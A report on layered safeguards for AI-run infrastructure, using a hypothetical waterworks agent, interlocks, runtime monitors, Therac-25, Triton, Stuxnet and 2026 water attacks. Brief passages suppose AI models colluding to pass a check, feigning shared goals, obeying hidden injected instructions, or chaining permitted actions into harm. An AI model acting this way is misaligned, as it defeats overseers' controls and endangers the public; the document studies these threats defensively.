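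Detection helps a great deal if it ends the attempts. If staff have a 10% chance of noticing each failed try and cutting the attacker off for good, the overall chance of success falls to about 1%, however many tries the attacker had planned. With a 1% chance of being cut off each time, it is about 9%. If nobody acts on the alarm, it stays at 63%.

### What keeps the layers independent

HSE advises preventing shared failures by using different technologies, separate power supplies, separate maintenance and test procedures, and physical distance. At the waterworks, this could mean a pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose, and a cut-off device that has its own probe and is tested by a different technician. A software fault in the dosing controller would affect neither. To defend against an attacker, the plant also needs somebody who can lock out an account after the first few suspicious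 commands.

AI can undo the independence of protection layers without any change to the plant's drawings. For example, a water utility might use one copy of a model to set chemical doses and a second copy to check them. The second copy may catch an operator's typing errors but miss the first copy's mistakes, because it is likely to misread muddy-water data in the same way. Both copies can also receive the same faulty update, or read the same maintenance report containing hidden instructions from an attacker.

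Using different models for different layers helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine language models judge the same 1,000 items and found that the panel was equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models are more likely to share errors if they come from the same developer or have the same base architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, so a utility that buys the best controller and the best monitor may get less independence between them.

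How often models fail together depends on the task. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 17 models in one comparison failed together on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, but on each of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. That would be enough for a monitor if a single objection could stop a dose, though a plant with 52 monitors would also have many false alarms. None of these experiments used plant data, and they measured only unintentional mistakes. Models that cooperated to get past a check could fail together far more often.

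Independence between plants matters as well. The IAEA's advisers noted in 2024 that small modular reactors on one site may share a control room, and that safety limits set for the failure of one module would be inadequate if several failed together. Waterworks that all use the same AI agent have a similar problem. A town with unsafe water can normally bring in tankers from its neighbours, but a bad update to the agent could make the neighbours' water unsafe on the same day.

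### Defence in depth against AI catastrophe

Several proposals apply the idea to advanced AI in general. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, set out to collect possible layers against AI failures that kill at least 100 people or cost at least $1 billion. Its own examples include background checks on staff and technical means to block the use of stolen models. One respondent suggested a hard-coded limit on how far a robot arm can move, the same kind of safeguard as a maximum dose. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an earlier edition of the report by Bengio and colleagues, also recommended layers that are independent of one another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) arranges the layers in order: evaluate the system, limit its autonomy and access, authorise its actions, monitor it and intervene. It warns that authorisation can become superficial, and that extra layers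 help only if they address the relevant failures and avoid unnecessary shared weaknesses.

Some researchers want numerical targets too. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that developers show regulators that their risks stay below set thresholds, and offers 1 in 100,000 as an illustration for widespread loss of control. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) suggests an equivalent of safety integrity levels for the most advanced AI, while acknowledging long-standing reservations about those levels in industry. Such figures probably cannot be verified at present. The IAEA's advisers set a target for future reactors of less than one case of severe core damage in 100,000 years of operation. They thought much smaller values would be difficult to validate, even though reactor engineers have long records of how pumps and valves fail.

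*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) presents the most direct challenge to the arithmetic. Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if their failures always coincided. Dung and Mai compared seven methods for making models safe against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a model that pretends to share its developers' goals. The three methods that are easiest to add to today's models, including training on human feedback, had almost all their weaknesses in common. Six of the seven methods were vulnerable to a model that behaves well in training but generalises dangerously outside it. The comparison is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory.

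They argue that developers should often prefer a method with different weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest, not that defence in depth is a mistake. The same reasoning favours external safeguards. Suppose a second output filter fails only 1% of the time overall, but 90% of the time when the first filter has failed. A crude limit on the pump that fails 10% of the time, whether or not the filters fail, would let through one-ninth as many of the dangerous doses that get past the first filter as the second filter would.

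## Interlocks and safety systems that override commands

An interlock can be as simple as a switch that cuts power to a caustic soda pump at a set limit. Where an accident could be serious, plants build this protection into a *safety instrumented system*, a set of sensors, logic, and valves or switches that is separate from the normal controls and brings the plant to a safe state.

Railways work on a similar principle. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a Norwegian university text, describes how the control centre can request a train movement but cannot overrule the signalling. An AI system in charge of the timetable could cause long delays, but it could not send two trains into the same section of track while the signalling worked.

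### From sensor to safe state

In a typical case from the oil and gas industry, the system protects a tank from excess pressure.

1. **Sensor.** A pressure transmitter that serves only the safety system measures the pressure in the tank.
2. **Logic solver.** A small computer or a relay circuit compares the reading with a trip point, which is higher than the level that sets off the operators' alarm.
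3. **Final element.** Above the trip point, the logic solver switches off the current to a small electric valve. This releases the air or hydraulic pressure that was holding the main shutdown valve open, and a spring closes it.

The command to close is the loss of a signal, so a cut cable or a dead power supply also closes the valve. Equipment is *fail-safe* if a fault or loss of power leaves it in its safe state. This design means that minor faults sometimes stop production unnecessarily. It also doesn't protect against every fault, since a spring cannot close a valve that has jammed open. According to Lundteigen, self-tests often catch 80% to 99% of the dangerous faults in a safety controller and 70% to 90% of those in sensors, but frequently none in a shutdown valve, so staff have to find a jammed valve by trying to close it.

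At the waterworks, a separate probe could measure how alkaline the water is after the caustic soda goes in, and a relay could keep the pump's power on only while the reading stayed below a limit. The agent could still order any dose, but the pump would stop once the reading reached the limit. The agent would have no command to restart it, so a person would have to go to the cabinet and reset the relay.

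### Two votes out of three

A single sensor can miss a real danger, and it can also stop the plant when nothing is wrong. Many safety systems therefore use three sensors and trip when at least two of them report danger. If each sensor misses a real danger with probability *p*, independently of the others, the system misses it only when two or three sensors fail together:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

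When *p* is 0.01, the result is about 0.0003, or one miss in roughly 3,400 demands instead of one in 100. The table compares this arrangement with simpler ones, assuming each sensor also has a 1% chance of a false alarm.

| The system trips when danger is reported by | Chance of missing a real danger | Chance of a false trip |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors | 0.01% | 1.99% |
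| Both of two sensors | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three sensors | 0.03% | 0.03% |

A safety system that shuts down equipment when either of two sensors detects danger catches more real dangers than one that requires two out of three sensors to agree. Plants pay for the third sensor because it reduces false shutdowns, which are expensive and may lead staff to bypass the system if they happen too often. If 5% of sensor failures are common-cause failures, which disable several sensors at once, the chance that the two-out-of-three system misses a danger rises from 0.03% to about 0.08%.

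Voting also gives some protection against tampering, since one falsified reading can neither cause nor prevent a trip, but it doesn't protect against someone who can change the program that counts the votes.

### Limits with nothing to reprogram

Some safeguards work without software or a network connection. In a relief valve, for example, a spring holds a disc against an opening in the vessel, and the valve opens when the pressure overcomes the spring. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022), from the research organisation MITRE, recommends such physical barriers, including dikes to contain spilled chemicals, alongside digital ones. It adds that safety logic built from relays is less exposed to cyberattack than a programmable controller.

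A physical limit can fail to prevent harm if it restricts the wrong quantity. Suppose the waterworks buys a pump that can add at most 20 milligrams of caustic soda per litre at the normal flow of water. The pump's size limits how much caustic soda it adds per hour, but the effect on people drinking the water depends on the concentration. At night, when the flow falls to a quarter of normal, the same pump at full speed would add 80 milligrams per litre. The engineers would need another interlock that slows or stops the pump when the flow drops.

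Many safeguards are partly physical. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the shutdown rods above the core, and when the current stops, gravity pulls the rods in and ends the chain reaction. No software can stop the rods from falling once the magnets are off. But a programmable system may control when the current is cut, and a fault in that system could leave the rods hanging. An independent manual switch removes much of this risk. Norwegian regulations, which Lundteigen quotes, require offshore oil and gas facilities to have a switch that lets control room staff bring the facility to a safe condition independently of its programmable parts.

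### Therac-25: software in place of interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It could produce either an electron beam or X-rays, and a turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each. The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits to monitor the beam and mechanical interlocks to keep the machine from operating unsafely. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) recounts that AECL chose not to duplicate all of these in the new machine and relied instead on software, which a single programmer had developed over several years.

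Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, which caused deaths and serious injuries. Some of the software errors appeared only when an operator typed a correction within a narrow window of time, so thousands of hours of ordinary use had not exposed them. Investigators later found related errors in the Therac-20's software, but these had injured nobody because the Therac-20 still had its hardware interlocks. The two machines differed in other ways too, but comparisons this close are rare in accident records.

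AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong beam energy at one in 100 billion, without justification. After the second overdose, AECL blamed a small switch and claimed that its repair had made the machine safer by five orders of magnitude, but more overdoses followed. The US Food and Drug Administration eventually concluded that software alone could not assure safety. The approved repairs included a circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation, whatever the software does.

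Leveson and Turner conclude that engineers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. They also warn against blaming the accidents on software alone, since AECL had been slow to investigate and had told users that overdoses were impossible. They observed in 1993 that software often controlled the hardware interlocks that industries had kept. Leveson made the same observation about hardware backups in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written about 30 years after the accidents.

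A utility with a good AI controller could repeat AECL's decision to remove hardware interlocks. If the dosing agent runs for two years without an accident, the old cut-off relay will look like an unnecessary expense. But the relay may be the reason there were no accidents, as the interlocks were on the Therac-20. A log of each time the relay cuts power would help the utility check this, though a relay that has never tripped may still be needed for a rare event.

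### Triton: an intrusion into the safety system

In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia tried to take over its safety system. Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) reconstructs the events from public reports. The intruders had entered the company's office network by May through a badly configured firewall. They used a stolen administrator password to reach an engineering workstation and, from there, the safety controllers. On 2 June, their malware, Triton, accidentally shut down one controller and halted the refinery. Engineers diagnosed a mechanical failure and restarted the plant after a week, which gave the intruders another two months to work.

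On 4 August, six safety controllers shut the plant down again because the programs on each controller's redundant processors no longer matched when the processors compared them. The shutdown lasted ten days and cost about $938,000 in revenue, but nobody was hurt. In the US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, prosecutors allege that the conspirators designed Triton to let the refinery run unsafely while appearing to run normally.

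The plant was lucky that the attackers made a mistake. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), bugs in Triton caused the anomaly that the controllers detected. The fail-safe design then worked as intended, but a better-written version of the malware might have put the same altered program into every processor, in which case the processors would have agreed with one another and redundancy would not have helped.

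A disabled safety system leads to an explosion only if something else pushes the plant into danger, but an intruder who has reached the control system can often do that too. A safety system that can be reprogrammed over a network is not independent of the other equipment on that network. At the Saudi plant, the same stolen access led towards both the control system and the safety system, so an analyst could no longer multiply their failure probabilities as if the two were separate layers.

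Triton was expensive to develop, and it worked against only one model of controller running certain versions of its internal software. AI that writes and debugs code well would probably lower that cost, and might also remove the kind of bug that exposed the intruders. An AI agent with an engineer's login would already have access to the workstation that the Triton intruders spent weeks trying to reach.

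The remedies are old and fairly cheap. The controllers had a physical key switch that can block program changes, but at the plant it was set to allow them. The FBI recommends controlling and auditing these keys, setting off an alarm whenever a controller is in programming mode, and placing safety systems on isolated networks. Software cannot turn the key, but an intruder may only have to wait until an engineer turns it for a legitimate update.

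### Runtime assurance for learned controllers

A fixed trip point works well for a quantity like pressure, but less well for a moving machine, where the danger depends on position, speed and direction together. *Runtime assurance* checks a complex controller while it runs and overrides it when necessary. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known version, Simplex, which has three parts. A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine, although nobody has proved it safe. A simple backup controller can bring the machine back to safety from a known set of conditions, called its *region of attraction*. A monitor predicts where the next command will lead and switches to the backup before the machine leaves that region.

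*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the backup doesn't have to be as capable as the neural network. It may only be able to slow down and stop. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that because the backup has a different design, it is less likely to share a fault with the network than a second copy of the network would be. Nesti and colleagues run the backup and the monitor in a separate, protected part of the computer, so an attack on the neural network's software should not reach them.

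In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested a Simplex design on a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path, as a delivery robot on a pavement might. A neural network that had learned from a human driver steered the robot. In three runs on an urban track, the robot strayed by at most 0.41 metres. The backup controller took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. The safety check took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at most, well within the 50 milliseconds between commands.

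Jäger and colleagues learned more about the monitor by deliberately injecting steering faults than from three runs with a network that mostly drove well. In an idealised simulation, predicting one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough for the monitor to keep the robot within its limit in all 4,000 runs. On the real robot, a one-step prediction let it stray by as much as 11.4 metres. Predicting ten steps ahead was enough in a more realistic simulation, but the real robot still exceeded the limit in some tests, by up to 11 centimetres. Only a 15-step prediction kept it within the limit in every set-up. The proof of safety applied to a mathematical model of the robot that left out effects such as slipping wheels.

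Other evidence also suggests that the override helps keep a system near its target state. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), removing both the override and the penalty for triggering it roughly doubled a measure of how far a simulated balancing cart strayed from its target state, and tripled it for a four-rotor drone. These systems are small, though, and Nesti and colleagues point out that predicting every state a system might reach becomes impractical when there are many variables. A chemical plant may have hundreds.

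### Harm made of permitted actions

An interlock checks one condition at a time, but some harm comes from a combination of actions. The waterworks agent might let the storage tank run low overnight to save electricity, then take a filter out of service for cleaning just before the morning peak in demand. Each action is routine, but together they could leave the town short of water. Engineers can block this combination by forbidding filter cleaning when the tank is low, but they cannot do the same for every combination. An agent with only 20 permitted actions has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible sets of three, even before accounting for order and timing.

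Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, measured a version of this problem in a driving simulator. They gave a car faulty instructions that could ruin its journey without causing a collision, for instance by making it skip a required checkpoint or enter a restricted area. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults in 108 runs, and the car completed its journey 44% of the time, the same rate as with no monitor. A monitor that also predicted the effect on the rest of the journey raised the completion rate to 73%.

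The better monitor depended on a complete list of what the journey required. A utility can write such a list for known hazards, but an agent looking for a harmful plan may find one the list doesn't cover. In every run that still failed, the monitor had detected a problem and triggered the fallback, but the fallback could not rescue the journey.

Many devices can also cause harm together while each stays within its limits. Suppose one company's AI system controls water heaters in 200,000 homes, and each heater may draw up to 5 kilowatts. If the system turns them all on in the same second, perhaps because electricity has just become cheaper, demand jumps by up to 1 gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. No heater has exceeded its limit, so none of the homes' interlocks act. The company could cap the number of heaters that switch on each minute, but it would have to enforce the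 cap on a server that the AI system cannot change. Without such a cap, the remaining protection is equipment that responds to the state of the whole grid.

### False readings

A safety system that relies on a sensor can fail if the sensor gives a wrong reading. When the Therac-25 delivered its overdoses, the beam was too intense for the chambers that measured the radiation, and they indicated a low dose. Three identical chambers would probably all have given the same wrong reading, so a two-out-of-three vote would not have caught the error. Sensors that work on different principles are a better defence. At the waterworks, a meter that measures how much caustic soda has left the storage drum could back up the alkalinity probe. If the two readings are inconsistent, the system can stop the pump even if it cannot determine which is wrong.

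A relief valve opens when the pressure itself overcomes the force of its spring, so an attacker cannot keep it shut by falsifying the readings in the control room.

False readings can also trip a plant that is running normally, so an attacker who cannot cause an explosion may still be able to cause a shutdown. A shutdown can be expensive even when all the equipment works safely, as it was for the Saudi refinery, which was idle for ten days. In a hospital's power supply or a city's water system, a shutdown may be the harm the attacker wants.

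### When there is no safe state

Stopping is the right response to danger in most oil and gas facilities, but Lundteigen lists industries where it is not. Some chemical processes have to run to completion because stopping early could cause a runaway reaction. A nuclear reactor still needs cooling after the chain reaction has ended. An aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches an airport. An airbag protects the driver in a crash but can cause one if it inflates during normal driving. Where no state is safe in all circumstances, Lundteigen advises choosing the state that suits the most critical operating mode.

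That choice requires designers to predict which circumstances matter most, and an attacker or a misbehaving agent can exploit the others. At the waterworks, where stopping all dosing would also end disinfection, the engineers can set a separate response for each chemical. For chlorine, this could be a fixed backup dose from a simple pump. That dose would be wrong for very dirty water, so it gives staff time to act but does not keep the water safe indefinitely.

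Safety systems cannot undo some harmful actions, such as shipping dangerous DNA or publishing instructions for a weapon. An interlock can help only before the action, for example by keeping a DNA synthesiser from starting an order that has not passed screening.

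## Separating networks and running a plant while disconnected

An interlock acts after a dangerous command has reached the equipment. Network separation is meant to stop the command earlier, by leaving no route from the internet or the office network to the controllers. It works against a remote attacker and against an AI agent that strays beyond its task on the office network. It does much less against an agent with its own account on the control system, because the utility has deliberately given that agent a route.

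### Zones, buffers, diodes and air gaps

The main international standards for industrial security, the IEC 62443 series, divide a plant into *zones*, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs, and *conduits*, the controlled links between them. At the waterworks, the dosing controllers could form one zone and the office computers another. A firewall on the conduit allows only approved kinds of traffic, so an office computer might request a chlorine reading but could not send a new set point.

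The standards grade zones by the threat they should withstand, from level 1 for accidental misuse to level 4 for a skilled, determined and well-funded group. AI makes these grades harder to assign. If AI lets an unskilled attacker work like a skilled one, a zone built for level 2 may face level 3 attacks from the same people as before.

A *buffer zone* is a group of servers between two networks. The plant copies its readings to a server in the buffer, and office staff read the copy. No connection runs directly between the office and plant networks, so an intruder in the office network has to take over a server in the buffer and then find a way from there into the plant network.

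A *data diode* is a link that can carry data in one direction only. Diodes commonly use optical fibre, with a light source but no detector at the plant's end and a detector but no light source at the office's end. The office side therefore cannot send a signal back, even if an attacker controls every computer there. Most network protocols require replies, though. A computer sending a file, for example, normally waits for confirmation that it has arrived. With a diode, a computer on the plant side has to supply those confirmations. The receiver also cannot request missing data, so the sender adds spare data or repeats the message. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), a guide to isolating industrial systems, warns that a badly deployed diode can disrupt operations by dropping the handshakes that open a connection.

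An *air gap* is the absence of any network connection. The table lists these arrangements from weakest to strongest, starting with virtual networks, which use software settings to divide traffic on shared equipment.

| Separation | What can still pass | Usual way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual networks | Whatever the settings allow | Someone changes the settings |
| Zones with firewalls between them | Approved traffic, often in both directions | A stolen login, or a harmful command in an approved format |
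| Buffer zone | Data copied through a server in the middle | Taking over that server |
| Outbound data diode | Readings going out | A second link that bypasses the diode, or a USB drive |
| Air gap | Nothing over a network | USB drives, laptops and links that nobody recorded |

The Australian Signals Directorate considers physical isolation the most effective protection. It considers virtual networks and similar settings minimally effective for separating networks and accepts them only as a temporary measure.

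The order of the last two rows can reverse in practice. Staff at an air-gapped waterworks still need readings for their reports, so somebody may carry them out on a USB drive every week, and the drive can also bring files in. A diode sends the readings automatically, so staff have fewer reasons to plug anything in. Both arrangements still need a way to bring in software updates.

### Why few gaps are complete

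Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, reached the control systems at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz even though they had no internet connection. It spread on USB drives and over local networks to the computers that engineers used to program the controllers. It then changed the speed of the centrifuges and damaged many of them while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Researchers later traced early infections to a handful of Iranian industrial companies, whose staff or files probably carried the worm into the plant.

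The air gap did make the attack much harder. Stuxnet's makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, couldn't count on controlling the worm once it was inside, so they needed detailed knowledge of the plant beforehand and had to program their decisions in advance. An AI model running on a plant workstation could make some of those decisions during the attack. It would have to run unnoticed on old hardware, which currently rules out the most capable models. As small models improve, air gaps will probably become less effective at limiting attackers in this way.

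Most air gaps fail for more ordinary reasons. A pump supplier wants to diagnose faults without sending an engineer, or an operator wants to check a remote tank from home at night, so somebody installs a connection. The Australian Signals Directorate tells operators to look for connections including suppliers' routine and emergency access, cloud services, mobile and satellite links, and links to other utilities. A plant's drawings may not show any connections that people added later.

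Network surveys find that complete separation is rare. *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026) reports research by the security company Forescout, which found that industrial and medical devices often share network segments with other business equipment. Forescout sells products for this problem, and a segment can be reasonably well protected without full isolation. Still, an analyst should ask for evidence before assuming that a plant is cut off from the internet.

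### The 2026 attacks on water systems

In late July 2026, attackers began locking American water utilities out of their own programmable logic controllers (PLCs). *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), an alert from the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency, reports that the attackers reached the PLCs over the internet and changed the devices' network addresses and passwords. Operators could no longer monitor the connected equipment, and in some cases could no longer control it. At least one organisation also found altered control programs at several sites.

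Some utilities lost water pressure and others had flooding. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. McLaughlin's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) reports that a water operator in Braham, Minnesota, arrived on a Monday morning to find the treatment plant's pump wasn't working. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, assessed that the most damaging attack was in Georgia, where attackers locked out operators and shut down a pumping station, according to Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026). Georgia's Clayton County Water Authority told customers to boil their water because of a loss of pressure, according to Straight Arrow's *12 states, 100 towns*.

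Counts of the attacks vary widely. The CSIS figures that Small Wars Journal reproduces add up to 55 attacks in nine states, 36 of them in Minnesota. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that CISA counted more than 100 exposed water systems that attackers had targeted in July alone. By October, Greig's *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (2026) cited hundreds of systems in at least 12 states. In December, McLaughlin's *Hacks on water facilities more widespread than previously thought, new research finds* (2026) put the total at thousands of industrial devices in more than two dozen countries. Part of the increase comes from counting devices instead of utilities, but the campaign was clearly much larger than it first appeared.

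The devices were easy to reach. SecureWorld reports that the most common set-up was a PLC wired directly to a cellular modem. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that many devices had no firewall or gateway between them and the internet. The trade group whose paper Greig covers wants binding rules for OT. It says that much of the affected equipment had default passwords or no passwords, and should not have been online.

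Some utilities may not have known about the connections. CISA (2026) warned even well-run utilities to check for undocumented modems installed by operators, suppliers or contractors, since routine scans could miss them. *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that contractors may have connected most of the exposed controllers without the utilities realising. The FBI and EPA add that several victims had similar network set-ups from outside companies, so an attack that worked on one of a contractor's customers could be repeated on others.

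Neither CISA's July alert nor the one from the FBI and the EPA mentions AI, and the attackers had little need for it. CSIS analysts consider Iran the likely culprit, and CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* lists earlier Iranian operations, including an April 2020 attempt to poison Israeli water by raising its chlorine level. Most of the 2026 attacks caused only limited disruption. But the attackers mainly changed passwords and addresses, so this is poor evidence of whether limits on chemical dosing would have held.

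Keeping controllers' key switches in the "run" position, as the FBI and EPA advise utilities to do, is a cheap safeguard that could have blocked Triton. The damage at each site also depended on what the controller did and whether staff could switch to manual operation.

### Faster attacks and slow patches

Attacks like these would be easy to automate, and criminals are already automating similar ones against office networks. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) covers *agentic offensive frameworks*, tools that use language models to run several stages of an intrusion. (CISA calls the agents "super intelligence", or SI, the term US agencies use for AI in 2026.) By November 2026, CISA had responded to many incidents involving these tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure.

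Most of CISA's advice would have been familiar ten years ago. CISA tells organisations to take equipment off the internet where they can, install security updates promptly, require a phishing-resistant login step, restrict permissions, and divide their networks. Its advice on detection is more specific to AI. CISA advises defenders to look for sudden bursts of activity and for security tools that have stopped working, and to name in advance the people who may carry out containment measures that the organisation has already approved and tested.

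*AI Attacks on OT* (2026), by the industrial security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, collects figures on the speed of these attacks. In one case that Google investigated, an agent tested 27 cloud permissions in 23 seconds. Microsoft tracked a group that tried to sign in to accounts at more than 2,250 organisations, making 2,900 attempts a minute. In several cases the group had privileged access to cloud systems within three hours of first contact, which is less than a night shift. These attacks were on office and cloud systems, and an attacker would need further steps to reach a pump.

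Many plants cannot patch faster, which is the usual response to faster attacks. Installing an update may mean stopping the process, and engineers have to test that the equipment still works afterwards. Suppose the waterworks can update its controllers only during shutdowns six months apart. If new patches are equally likely to appear on any day, it will install only about one in sixty within three days of their release. Shutting down every three months would raise that to about one in thirty. Some equipment has no patch at all, as the title of Udinmwen's article indicates.

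Ampyx Cyber therefore argues that owners who can't patch within days should cut internet exposure first, because it is the one part of the timetable they control. An attacker can't use a flaw in a controller they can't reach. The consultancy recommends putting control systems behind a single managed entry point and treating its upkeep as the main task. It cites the internet-scanning company Censys, which counted 134,000 industrial hosts exposed to the internet. Ampyx Cyber sells advice on this subject, but the water attacks support its argument, since reachable devices with weak passwords mattered more in them than unpatched flaws.

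An attacker who finds a flaw in the gateway, the single entry point, can reach every controller behind it, so the owner has to patch the gateway quickly even if patches to the controllers can wait. Patching the gateway is easier than patching the controllers, because updating one gateway doesn't usually mean stopping the pumps. Disconnecting from the internet doesn't close the route through the office network.

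Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has likewise found that the attacks exploit no new weaknesses (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). That finding applies to the tools attackers were using in November 2026, which often ran on cheap open models. On 1 December the NCSC reported what it called a significant step up in capability. Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which contained no deliberately planted flaw (KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026). If attackers can use AI to find flaws that the manufacturer doesn't know about, no patch will be ready, which strengthens the case for reducing exposure.

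Geller (2026), in *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow*, reports that neither published vulnerabilities nor hacking campaigns have made much difference to how much important infrastructure its owners leave online.

### CI Fortify: a plan for disconnecting

Few plants can stay completely disconnected all the time, so governments have begun asking them to be able to disconnect when necessary. On 28 July 2026, CISA and its Australian counterpart published the *CI Fortify* guide with the FBI and other partners (CISA, 2026), a day after the first incidents that water utilities reported to the FBI.

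In the guide, *physical separation* means that vital systems share no active equipment, such as switches or servers, with other networks. *Isolation* is the ability to cut the remaining links and keep working. The Australian Signals Directorate sets out six steps towards isolation, which the waterworks could apply as follows.

1. **Identify vital systems.** Find the minimum needed to deliver safe water: the intake pumps, filters, dosing controllers and their operator screens. Billing can wait.
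2. **Identify critical customers.** List those who depend on the water most, such as a hospital, and set the daily volume they need.
3. **Group systems by importance and trust.** The dosing controllers shouldn't share a zone with a visitor-badge printer.
4. **Map every connection.** Record what each link carries, who owns it, and how long the plant can do without it.
5. **Build isolation points.** Install places where staff can physically cut the links, and remove dependencies that would make the cut harmful.
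6. **Write and test the plan.** Keep a paper copy, since the electronic one may be on the wrong side of the cut.

The fifth step is probably the hardest, because dependencies are easy to overlook. A control system may get its clock signal from the internet, check passwords against a directory on the office network, or keep its backups on shared storage. After disconnection, the pumps would keep turning, but an operator might be unable to log in. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends isolating all vital systems together in a test, because testing only one or two may miss dependencies between them and the rest.

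A plant can disconnect in stages. The guide's example is a fictional electricity transmission company that works through five stages as a threat grows. The first stage blocks remote workers from the control systems, and the second blocks remote access from within the company's own buildings. The third cuts all links between the office and the plant, the fourth drops less important links to other plants, and the fifth isolates the vital systems completely. The company decides in advance what will trigger each stage.

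Those triggers have to suit the speed of the attack. If a company holds a meeting before each stage of isolation, an automated intruder could reach the controllers before the later stages begin. Automatic triggers would be faster, but an attacker could force a plant into isolation by setting off false alarms. A reasonable compromise is to let the shift supervisor cut the office link without asking anyone, and to leave the decision on complete isolation to senior staff.

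The plan also affects where a utility should put its AI. The waterworks agent runs on the office network, so the third stage would cut it off from the pumps, which is what the utility wants if the agent is the source of danger. If the agent ran on a server inside the vital zone, isolation would leave it connected to the equipment and keep outside experts from helping. A utility should therefore keep an agent outside the zone it plans to isolate, and the plant should have another way to do the agent's work. Cutting off a plant is also much simpler than shutting down a wider network on which many organisations depend.

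iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* reports that Australia wants operators to be ready for three months of separation, and ProcessOnline's *Critical industries need to know how to isolate, rather than ignore* explains that essential services should be able to run for that long without the internet or their corporate networks. Australia's guide for operators sets out best practice and has no legal force of its own. It says complete isolation won't be feasible for every operator, such as one whose widely spread sites have to communicate over a telephone company's lines. For those links it recommends strong encryption on dedicated devices.

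### Whether plants can run alone

An isolated plant can still run automatically. The waterworks' dosing loop needs only a probe, a PLC and a pump, so it can keep working with every outside link cut. Staff have to run the plant by hand when they can no longer trust or reach the controllers. That could happen in an isolated plant too, because an intruder may have altered the controllers before anyone cut the links. Only 15% of respondents to the SANS Institute survey said they could fully sustain manual operation for 48 hours, and Australia's three-month target is about 45 times as long.

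In December 2015, attackers took over operators' computers at three regional electricity distribution companies in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers at substations, leaving about 225,000 customers without power. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The attackers had also damaged the devices that carried remote commands to the substations, so the companies had to run parts of their networks manually for months afterwards. The recovery depended on breakers that a person could close on the spot and crews who knew how to do it, and a more automated grid might have neither.

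In March 2019, ransomware spread through the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer. The company cut the links between its sites and moved many of them to manual work. Staff used printed instructions, and in some places retired employees who remembered the older methods helped them. The smelters kept producing at close to normal levels, but the division that shapes aluminium into parts for customers fell to about half its usual output at first, partly because it relied on computers for its orders. The attack cost the company tens of millions of dollars, even though it refused to pay the ransom.

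In both cases people ran equipment they already understood, and the attackers did not keep adapting once staff had disconnected it. More recently, CISA reported that the July attacks on American water utilities led to sustained manual operation, so at least some small utilities could operate without their controllers for a while.

Plants also need this ability when nobody has attacked them. In mid-November 2026, technology outages affected Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the aviation regulator grounded flights across the country. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. AI may have contributed indirectly, because organisations were rushing to patch flaws that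 AI had found, and hurried patches can cause faults. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such patching.

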